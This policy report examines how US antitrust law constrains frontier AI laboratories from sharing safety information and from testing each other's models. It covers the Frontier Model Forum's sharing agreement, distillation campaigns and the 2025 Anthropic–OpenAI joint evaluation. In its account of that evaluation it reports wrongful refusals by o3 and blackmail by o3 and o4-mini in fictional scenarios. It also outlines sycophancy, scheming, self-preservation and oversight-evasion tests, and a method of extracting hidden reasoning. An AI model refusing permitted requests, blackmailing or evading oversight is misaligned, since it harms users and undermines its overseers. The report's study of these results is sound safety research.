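# Non-binding guidance on safety information sharing and joint testing among frontier AI laboratories

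## Why AI laboratories ask for guidance before they cooperate on safety

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete for customers, staff and investment. They also face some of the same dangers, such as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They could address some of these dangers better together, by warning each other of flaws, testing each other's models or agreeing on safety practices, but competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits how rivals may cooperate. A government can clarify these limits through non-binding guidance, an official text in which an authority explains how it interprets the law, or what it would like companies to do, without creating a legal duty or an immunity. Laboratories have asked US regulators for such guidance since at least 2023.

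Suppose a laboratory's security team finds a way of wording requests that makes its model ignore its safeguards. Rival models went through similar training, so the trick probably works on them too, and the researchers want to call a competing company that afternoon. A company lawyer has to decide what they may say. Describing the trick seems harmless, but the rival will also ask which models it affects, including one still in development, how long the repair will take, and whether next month's launch will slip. The answers would all be useful for safety, but some are also what a competitor would most like to know. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a 2026 article whose authors advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, describes much the same situation, in which researchers find a risk that reaches beyond their own model and there is little time to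 fix it, but in-house lawyers find the law too unclear to let them contact the other company directly.

### Seven forms of cooperation

A warning of this kind is one of several ways laboratories might cooperate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a legal paper on US antitrust policy, lists seven forms of direct cooperation and gives a reason for each.

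| Form | What the laboratories do | What it should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Build and run standard safety evaluations together, or probe each other's models for weaknesses | Detect dangerous behaviour that one laboratory's own tests miss |
| Incident sharing | Tell each other about safety failures and near misses | Stop one laboratory from repeating another's mistake |
| Exchange of methods | Share evaluation measures, good practice and alignment techniques (ways of making a model act as its developers intend) | Spread what works and avoid duplicate effort |
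| Pooled computing | Give each other access to computing power for safety work | Allow faster and more intensive tests, and help smaller laboratories |
| Joint models | Create models together for use in safety tests | Provide common tools for comparing laboratories |
| Developmental pause | Agree to stop development if a model crosses a safety threshold | Gain time to investigate and repair |
| Standards | Write and adopt open technical standards for evaluating and governing models | Raise the minimum level of safety and make audits easier |

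AI laboratories already cooperate on safety in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's public models in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement.

The seven forms of cooperation differ considerably in how much they would concern a competition lawyer. Sharing a description of a flaw takes nothing away from customers, but a pause means that competing companies have agreed to supply fewer products or to supply them later.

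### What US antitrust law forbids, and who can sue

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal statute of 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so it applies only when there is an agreement. It does not apply to a laboratory that finds a flaw and postpones its own launch without agreeing to do so with anyone, even if rivals draw the same conclusion and wait as well. But an agreement doesn't require a signed contract. The Justice Department's manual on criminal antitrust cases counts an "understanding or meeting of the minds" between competitors, as Felstead notes, so a phone call that ends with both sides saying they will hold back their launches could count as an agreement.

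How hard an agreement is to defend depends on its type. Courts ordinarily treat price fixing, the division of markets and output restrictions (agreements between rivals to produce, develop or release less, or later) as illegal per se, which means they presume harm and hear no justification. Felstead imagines two laboratories that agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford to keep paying for safety research. Their good motive would not be a defense. Most other agreements, and most US antitrust cases, come under the rule of reason, in which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar kind of arrangement, or in an industry whose product could not exist without some cooperation, so a laboratory with a novel safety agreement may not know in advance which test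 it will face.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that laboratories cannot count on a court to accept safety as a justification under the rule of reason. The warning draws on a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court rejected the defence. Joint testing is presumably easier to defend than a promise to delay release, which has to be justified by safety itself. Laboratories can argue that a better-tested model is a better product, which is an argument about competition.

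The most important concept for the phone call is competitively sensitive information, which means non-public facts, such as prices, costs, customers or release plans, that help rivals predict each other's moves. Companies that can predict each other have less reason to compete hard, so exchanging such facts can do harm even without any agreement on prices or launches. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal briefing from the autumn of 2026, compares sharing threat indicators, model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques to ordinary cybersecurity work. It places discussion of model capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation closer to the legal limit. On that view, the researchers may describe their trick but should not discuss the launch date. Asking which models the trick affects is awkward, because an honest answer could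 reveal what an unreleased model can do.

Several parties could bring an antitrust case against the company. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' laws, and a federal decision not to act does not bind them. Private plaintiffs, such as customers and competitors, bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC. They can join in class actions and claim treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove. Leading AI developers have already been accused of coordinating to slow the technology down, in a new lawsuit mentioned in Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

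### Guidance, exemptions and duties

Calls for "legal clarity" often run together guidance, exemptions and legal duties, although a lawyer would give different advice under each.

An agency issues guidance to explain how it intends to use its own powers. Judges may find the text persuasive, as Mondaq points out, but they need not follow it, and a private plaintiff can still sue. An exemption, by contrast, is a statute that takes conduct outside competition law, so an agency cannot create one by policy statement. Congress passed one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information for cybersecurity purposes. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bill that would do something similar for AI security risks.

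If a statute required every laboratory to stop work on a model that crossed a defined danger threshold, laboratories that stopped would be obeying the law, which Felstead does not consider a conspiracy. The European Union's AI Act already imposes less drastic duties. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report, which improves safety practice across the industry without any agreement between rivals.

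Guidance can permit cooperation or encourage it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC gave permission when they announced that they did not regard antitrust as a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. This removed a fear but left companies to decide whether to share anything. The Justice Department's memo of 3 December 2026 on corporate use of AI is closer to encouragement. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo sets out what prosecutors look for in a company's internal controls and offers credit for a sound compliance programme, while its cover page includes the assurance that it "creates no new legal obligations". As she describes it, the memo is about how a company manages its own AI.

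If officials only encouraged laboratories to tell each other more, the lawyer would still not know what happens if her colleagues say too much on the phone call.

### Does uncertainty deter lawful cooperation?

In June 2023, Anthropic asked US regulators to issue guidance on which safety coordination current antitrust law permits. It made the request in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), a reply to a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. (Felstead dates the comment to 2024, but the consultation's docket is from 2023.) Anthropic thought that sensible coordination around "consumer-friendly standards" already seemed possible, and it did not ask for an exemption.

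The argument for such requests is about incentives. In a 2019 paper that Felstead quotes, Amanda Askell and colleagues described safety as a collective action problem in which all the laboratories would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it is in its interest to defect. Antitrust risk makes cooperation even less attractive. The lawyer also has reason to refuse the call. If she approves it and it goes well, most of the benefit goes to the public, but if it goes badly, the company faces years of litigation and perhaps treble damages. She may refuse even if she doesn't think the call is illegal, because the answer depends on the particular facts and takes time to work out, and nobody is likely to blame her for refusing.

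US agencies have accepted this reasoning before. In their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, they acknowledged that seeing antitrust law as hostile may deter companies from useful joint projects. In 2014 they found that some companies hesitated to share information on cyber threats because advisers had warned them about antitrust.

The most specific testimony about AI concerns distillation, the practice of training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed industrial-scale Chinese attempts to distill their models. In testimony quoted by Just Security, Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told lawmakers that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how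 to counter it at all. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information on the practice but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. They had some reason for caution. When a journalist asked about the partnership later that month, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to discuss it specifically but added that "it's certainly something that we monitor in the AI space", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

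Nobody seems to have measured how much cooperation antitrust law has prevented, and many of those who say "a lot" want the law changed. Just Security's article relies partly on off-the-record remarks by laboratory employees and on a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI about how risk-averse legal teams would behave. The article also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may keep the companies from cooperating. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says only that fear of regulators "potentially" explains why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025. An ordinary wish to protect trade secrets would explain it just as well. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead attributes this to the laboratories' lack of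 confidence that the others would follow, rather than to antitrust law.

Officials have their own reasons to doubt that the laboratories need guidance. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said on 17 September 2026 that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting and that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg report in Spanish, includes this remark and adds that in the same few days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a limited antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, had also said then that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, evidently without waiting for new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, maintains that the law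 does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Miller, a practising lawyer, also thinks, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that the laboratories have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects established companies of "moat-digging", or trying to keep newcomers out.

Woodward's point lost some of its force within weeks. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators by 7 October. But they wanted an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown, which is a much larger request than asking whether a company may warn a rival about a flaw.

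The lack of measurement seems a much better reason to refuse an exemption than to refuse guidance, which an agency can issue with little effort and later amend or withdraw. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took roughly this view, resisting an exemption but seeing value in guidance. One opponent of an exemption acknowledged that going without it "risks chilling procompetitive conduct". In an earlier round of questions, another expert told the Chamber that bright lines are very helpful in counselling clients. These experts have long experience in the field, so their views are decent evidence that guidance changes legal advice, but weaker evidence about what clients then do.

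The most direct evidence would be a count of safety projects that company lawyers stopped or cut down on antitrust grounds, compared with the number that failed for other reasons. Legal privilege would keep most of the records private, but an outside body could collect the figures in confidence and publish totals. The timing of cooperation offers a rougher test. The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the guidelines of 2000 were withdrawn, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint exercise the same year. Cooperation might have grown faster with guidance in place, but this sequence is slight evidence that those general guidelines did not matter much to the laboratories.

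Comparing how much laboratories share on different topics may be more revealing. If fear of the law holds them back, they should share least where the law is most uncertain, whereas if rivalry does, they should share least where their secrets are most valuable. These are usually the same topics. Release plans, for example, are both legally risky to share and commercially valuable. Distillation is a partial exception, because the US laboratories have a common interest in stopping outsiders from copying their models, yet by Meserole's account they still did not discuss countermeasures. This is a single case, reported by the head of an industry-supported body, but it is the kind that can help distinguish the two explanations.

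A laboratory's request to the Justice Department would show which terms of a planned arrangement its lawyers are unwilling to approve on their own. On 8 July 2026, the Department relaunched the procedure by which a company can ask whether the Department currently intends to challenge such an arrangement (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Answers often take months, which is too long for a security team with an urgent flaw, but a laboratory could apply now for review of a standing arrangement to exchange warnings about such flaws.

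## Sharing information on flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities

In March 2025 all six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed a standing, voluntary agreement to tell each other about flaws in frontier models, threats to them and their dangerous capabilities. The Forum has published an outline of the agreement but little about how it works day to day, and whether rivals can lawfully share information depends largely on such details.

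### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate to build a channel for safety information since its launch in July 2023. It began with material that its members were publishing anyway. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and when OpenAI published its threat reports. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what else the companies could share and what legal protection they would need.

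The agreement covers three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission. A member might share who is behind an attack, how they carry it out or what technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

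A competition lawyer would probably worry most about capabilities of concern. In computer security, companies regularly warn each other about vulnerabilities and threats. But a laboratory that reports a dangerous new capability also reveals something about how good its model is. The Forum has not said publicly whether members share such findings before a model's release, when they would be most useful both for safety and to a competitor.

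Recipients may use shared information only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, lists nine, including improving threat detection, designing safety evaluations, repairing the recipient's own weaknesses and generating synthetic training data to close a known safety gap. Several entries include the limit "for safety and security purposes only". The restriction matters because a collection of jailbreaks also shows where a rival's product is weak, and a sales team could use that to compete against it.

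The Forum has said more about what companies share and who should receive it than about how the information gets from one company to another. A company that finds something is not obliged to share it, and anything it does share has to fit one of the three categories. The information then passes through what the Forum calls its legal and technical infrastructure, which is meant to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. It should finally reach the teams that work directly on the risk concerned.

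The Forum's public accounts don't cover who checks an item before it goes out, whether every member receives everything, whether recipients learn which company sent it, how long the process takes, or what happens to a company that misuses what it receives. Some secrecy is sensible, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But knowing who does the checking seems unlikely to help them, and a competition authority would presumably ask about it early on.

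### What the members say they have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported on the agreement's first year. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the arrangement to write guidance and assemble evaluation datasets on dual-use prompts, which are biology or cybersecurity requests that could come from a researcher or an attacker. In its May brief, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

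Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that the Forum had established its information-sharing mechanism. For details of what had been shared through it, his written statement referred lawmakers to the February update. He also asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public can obtain information that a company has volunteered to an agency.

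All this evidence comes from the Forum itself, which depends on its members' support and wants the channel to look useful. It has not said how many items members have shared or named a flaw that one member fixed after a warning from another. Its statements would be true whether members exchanged hundreds of items a month or a handful a year. OpenAI has since said that it shared its findings on one attack through the Forum, so at least one member has confirmed that the channel has been used. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category without revealing much.

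Membership also raises a competition question because the agreement started with the Forum's members only. A laboratory outside the group may learn of a jailbreak later than six of its competitors, leaving its customers less safe in the meantime. In February the Forum announced plans to try voluntary sharing with other frontier AI companies. Including them would reduce the risk that only established companies receive safety information, although each new member also makes a leak more likely.

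### Sharing, reporting and responding

Public discussion often treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing. The Forum's brief separates them as follows.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually before anything has gone wrong | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
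| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Actors | Companies, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive the reports | The company's own teams and affected parties |

These differences affect the antitrust risk. Laboratories that share information voluntarily have made an agreement with competitors, while a company that reports an incident to a regulator because the law requires it has not. The Frontier Model Forum told a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

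Reporting rules can also discourage sharing. If a laboratory's model tries and fails to get around a restriction in a test, nobody is harmed and the event is probably too minor for a formal report, but other laboratories would like to know about it. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit such near misses better. It warns that companies will share less if telling each other about a near miss could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. This is plausible, though the Forum's members would have to file the reports and so have an interest in keeping the duty narrow.

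Rival laboratories would have the least time to consult a lawyer when responding to an incident. The Forum's brief names several outsiders who might help a company contain an incident, including lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies, but it does not name other laboratories. Yet an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may use it on all of them within hours. The agreement allows members to use shared information to prepare their response plans, and they could settle at that stage what their security teams may tell each other in an emergency.

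### Why an exchange can be unlawful without a price agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act can apply to an agreement to exchange information even if the companies never discuss prices. Courts assess such an exchange under the rule of reason. They may also treat it as evidence of a more serious agreement, such as one on prices.

For an example of the harm, suppose two laboratories are each about to release a model and are considering a price cut in case the other launches first. If one learns that its rival's launch has slipped by three months, it no longer needs to cut its price or hurry. Customers then pay more or wait longer, even though neither company has promised anything.

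*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) is the Supreme Court's main case on the subject. Plasterboard makers had telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering particular customers. They argued that they needed these calls to comply with another law, which restricted price discrimination but let a seller match a competitor's lower offer. The Court held that a seller needed only a good-faith belief about the competing offer, and could usually form one without calling the competitor. It also declined to treat exchanges of price information as illegal per se, because they can make a market more competitive. Their effect depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and exchanges of current prices are the most likely to harm competition.

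In the case of the telephone calls, the companies had a good reason to want the information, but they could have met the legal requirement while revealing less. A laboratory that wants to tell a rival about a danger should expect to be asked whether each detail it includes is necessary.

Lower courts have since worked out which features of the information matter. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that exchanged salary data, a federal appeals court considered how old and how specific the data were and whether the public could see them. Old data are little help in predicting a competitor's next move. Averages make it hard to tell what any one company is doing, provided that enough companies contribute. Published data help customers as well as rivals. The same exchange does more harm in a market with few sellers, such as frontier AI, because each seller can more easily watch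 the others and adjust.

In their 1996 policy statements on health care, the Justice Department and the FTC set specific thresholds for these features. They said they would ordinarily not challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, and no provider accounted for more than a quarter of it. Companies in other industries also relied on these "safety zones", according to the American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), a think tank's comment to the two agencies. The agencies withdrew the statements in 2023.

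The Justice Department's 2026 settlement with Agri Stats shows that using a third party does not by itself remove antitrust risk. Agri Stats collected data from meat processors and sold them reports on their industry. The Department alleged that the reports contained competitively sensitive information that helped the processors raise prices and reduce output. The reports left out company names, but readers could allegedly still identify the competitors. A settlement is not a court ruling, but the allegations are a useful warning for the Frontier Model Forum, which has so few members (six) that removing a company's name from an item may do little to hide its identity.

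Safety information can't easily satisfy the old safety zones. Most warnings about a jailbreak would be useless after a three-month delay, and five jailbreaks can't be averaged. Two federal appeals courts recently decided cases on pricing software by asking whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The Forum's members pool such information on purpose, so their best defence is that it concerns safety rather than commercial matters. The American Action Forum considers sharing "non-economic data" unlikely to raise competitive concerns, and a description of a jailbreak doesn't reveal prices, costs or output to a rival unless someone adds those facts.

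### Four items, from safest to riskiest

No court has graded safety information item by item. The list below orders four things a laboratory might want to share, based on Mondaq's distinction between ordinary cybersecurity warnings and discussion of capabilities or release plans, and on the features that courts consider.

An attack signature is the safest kind of information to share. It is a pattern that helps a defender recognise an attack, such as the structure of a jailbreak or the common features of a group of fake accounts. It closely resembles the technical threat data that US agencies described in their 2014 statement on cybersecurity as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The sender can remove the names of legitimate customers, the volume of traffic and the names of unreleased models. The recipient doesn't need these details to look for the pattern in its own records or try the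 jailbreak on its own models. Removing them also resolves one difficulty with the researchers' phone call, since the researchers don't have to say which of their future models the trick affects.

With a common scale, the sender could tell the recipient how serious the flaw is without sharing any test results. The Forum published a draft scale in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the draft rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of cyberattack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

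An incident report is a little riskier because it includes more detail. To learn from it, other laboratories need the sequence of events, the cause, the reason the safeguards failed and the repair that worked, but not the customer's name, the money lost or the new date of a launch that the incident delayed. Once the danger has passed, the month is usually enough in place of exact dates. If an attack is still going on, the date matters, but the sender can give it in a short warning and send the full report later.

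An evaluation score for an unreleased model is hard to share safely. If a laboratory finds that its next model can carry out most steps of a cyberattack on its own, competitors could learn from the exact score how strong the model is, and the existence of a score would suggest that a launch is approaching. The laboratory can instead state that a model has passed a certain danger threshold and omit its name, size and ordinary test results, although competitors may still guess a good deal about it.

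A laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its model could share the test instead of the result. Other laboratories would receive the tasks and the method that brought out the dangerous behaviour, and run them on their own models. This preserves much of the safety value, but the other laboratories wouldn't learn that a model has already reached that level, and without that news they might not run the test promptly. The laboratory could give the news to a government body, which could then warn everyone. Many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, as Meserole told the subcommittee. Otherwise, the laboratory could give the score to a clean team, which is a group of staff at the other company who have no part in its product decisions.

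A training schedule is the riskiest of the four. It shows when a laboratory will start and finish a training run and how much computing power it has set aside, which lets a competitor estimate when the next model will arrive and how good it will be. Very little of this matters for safety. Another laboratory might want to know at which stages of training its rival stops to test for dangerous capabilities, but the rival can explain this without giving dates or amounts of computing power, for example by saying that it tests each time the computing used so far doubles. If the laboratories need the dates, they are probably trying to coordinate when they train or release models, which is a different kind of agreement.

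Removing commercially sensitive details works well for warnings about flaws and threats because those warnings mostly don't depend on a lab's business plans. But a single fact about an unreleased model's dangerous capabilities can be both essential to the warning and commercially sensitive, so it cannot be edited out. Guidance would therefore be most useful for the Forum's category of capabilities of concern.

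### Attempts to copy models

Distillation is harder to classify, because sharing information about it protects both the public and the laboratories' profits. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum about adversarial distillation, their name for training on a model's outputs without permission. The companies wanted to detect attempts, find out who was responsible and stop the attempts from succeeding. The report, which the Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relied mainly on people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment.

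The Justice Department neither approved nor objected. Assefi, its antitrust chief at the time, had told a conference in March that the government wanted to give businesses better guidance on collaboration (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). On 16 April, besides the remark about monitoring, he told Semafor's audience that he wanted America to be an AI giant and was open to "creative solutions". But he also wanted to be sure that companies did not break the rules on information sharing, and called cracking down on unlawful collaborations part of his division's core mission, so a company lawyer could have quoted him in support of either decision.

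The sharing continued regardless. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in early July. The operators sought the models' protected reasoning, which a model produces before its answer and OpenAI hides from users. One method was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation and get the model to decrypt and transcribe it in another. OpenAI attributed a core group of the operators to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, and said that it had passed its findings to the Forum and the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.

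Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported that by November, OpenAI was also giving other model providers indicators of compromise, the technical traces that reveal such an attack. In April, Bloomberg's sources had said such sharing was limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Antitrust experts were still asking for clearer guidance in November. OpenAI also published some of its defensive lessons. Publishing them is a simple way to avoid the problem of private exchanges between rivals, but it also lets attackers read them.

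OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues that distillation is a safety risk because a copied model can acquire the original's skills without its safeguards, and may then help with a cyberattack that the original would have refused to assist. To test part of this, OpenAI trained some copies of a base model on what users normally see, which includes final answers and summaries of the reasoning, and others on the full reasoning. The models trained on the full reasoning generally did better in cybersecurity tests. This is reasonable evidence that hidden reasoning transfers dangerous skills, although OpenAI ran the study itself. It also shows why a competitor would want the reasoning for ordinary products.

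The companies have a large commercial interest in stopping unauthorised distillation. US officials have estimated that it costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg, and Chinese models built this way could undercut them on price. The companies also define the offence in commercial terms. They look for attempts that violate their terms of service, and laboratories often allow outsiders to distil a model for products that do not compete with theirs. A startup could therefore break the terms even if its copy had excellent safeguards, and a permitted user might comply without having any.

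Antitrust law does not require the laboratories to prove a safety motive, however. In a 1925 case, *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States*, the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to protect their own money by exchanging information about contracts, so that builders could not trick them into delivering more cement than a job required. If distillers similarly use fake accounts to obtain what a laboratory would not knowingly sell them, laboratories should be able to defend exchanging the traces those distillers leave on the same ground. This commercial argument may even be safer in court than a safety argument, given how the Supreme Court treated safety as a justification in the engineers' case. But a breach of terms of service is not always fraud, so the precedent may not cover every case of copying.

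How the laboratories use the traces matters more. If each company checks its own accounts against them and decides for itself whom to block, the companies are still acting independently. If they agree to cut off a named developer together, they are boycotting a competitor, and courts have sometimes treated boycotts as illegal per se. Jointly charging more for access to reasoning, or withholding it from all customers, would also affect people who have never copied anything. One of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

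The line between safety and commercial protection matters for the Forum's agreement, which allows recipients to use information only for safety and security, and for any official guidance that covers only "safety information". One test is whether the laboratories would still want a measure if the copied model had safeguards as good as the original's. They would lose much of the safety reason for stopping the extraction of cyberattack skills, but they would want to stop a cheap copy that writes marketing text just as much as before. Most distillation campaigns will probably collect both kinds of output at once, so guidance that mentions distillation by name, as Meserole requested, would be more useful than a general permission to share safety information.

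## Testing each other's models

A laboratory that lets a competitor test its model gives that competitor much the same access that distillers seek through fake accounts so they can train their own models on its outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic took this risk when they tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, but only with models that any customer could already use. Testing an unreleased model could prevent a dangerous launch, but it would also show a competitor what the laboratory plans to release.

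### The exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's account. OpenAI's account (OpenAI, 2025) has nearly the same title.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
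|---|---|---|
| The other company's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Own models, for comparison | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Access | Public developer interface (API), with some safety filters relaxed | The same |
| Behaviours | Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, ability to evade oversight | Following instructions in the right order of authority, resisting jailbreaks, hallucination (stating false facts), scheming |

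The filters that the companies relaxed run outside the model and would have blocked many of the tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves and not to ChatGPT or the Claude app, which have extra protections.

In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude played the user in conversations with the model being tested. It created unusual situations from a set of 250 short scenario descriptions and continued each conversation for dozens of turns. Another copy of Claude then scored the tested model's behaviour, in most cases without information identifying that model. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

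No model from either company turned out to be egregiously misaligned, though all of them did something worrying in at least some artificial settings. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. o3's caution also led it to wrongly refuse requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate set of fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to misbehave, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

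OpenAI's tests also gave mixed results. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score in a test of keeping a password secret. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini on a standard set of jailbreaks, but OpenAI checked many of the answers by hand and attributed most of the gap to mistakes by its automatic grader. Without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more and got more wrong. OpenAI also tested for scheming by running each model through 13 scenarios 100 times each, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

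Both companies warn against using these figures to rank the models. In most of its tests, Anthropic had models call software tools in a text format it had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had to modify the blackmail scenarios for o3 and o4-mini, so their rates are not comparable with other models'. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that its testers had developed to make particular models fail, so these tests could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI's grader also made more mistakes on the Claude models, typically when a model declined politely or redirected the user instead of refusing outright.

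The companies seem to have learned more from the exercise about their tests than about unknown dangers. OpenAI reported that the problems Anthropic found in its models generally matched its existing research priorities, although a few scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, tested areas it did not normally prioritise. Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models and improved its testing tools. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising.

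### Why the companies tested only released models

Neither company mentions antitrust law when explaining its choice of models. Anthropic wanted a representative sample of OpenAI's most widely used models, and OpenAI compared Claude with the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. The antitrust explanation comes from commentators. In his 2025 paper, Felstead called the restriction to public models a potential shortfall and hoped that legal reform would allow deeper collaboration. In a March 2026 article, he suggested fear of regulators as a possible cause. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cited that article in a comment to the US antitrust agencies, as one of two examples of a pattern in which "legal uncertainty narrows the scope of permissible cooperation". Neither commentator quotes anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic on why the exercise left out unreleased models, so Felstead's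 guess gained credibility mainly by being repeated.

The companies may have tested only released models for simpler reasons than legal risk. Released models have a working public interface, and testing them cannot spoil a launch. Relations between the companies were also poor. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month the findings came out, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. A company with that suspicion would hesitate to hand over an unreleased model even if the law plainly allowed it. Lawyers may still have privately advised against sharing unreleased models, but neither company has published anything about the exercise that shows they did.

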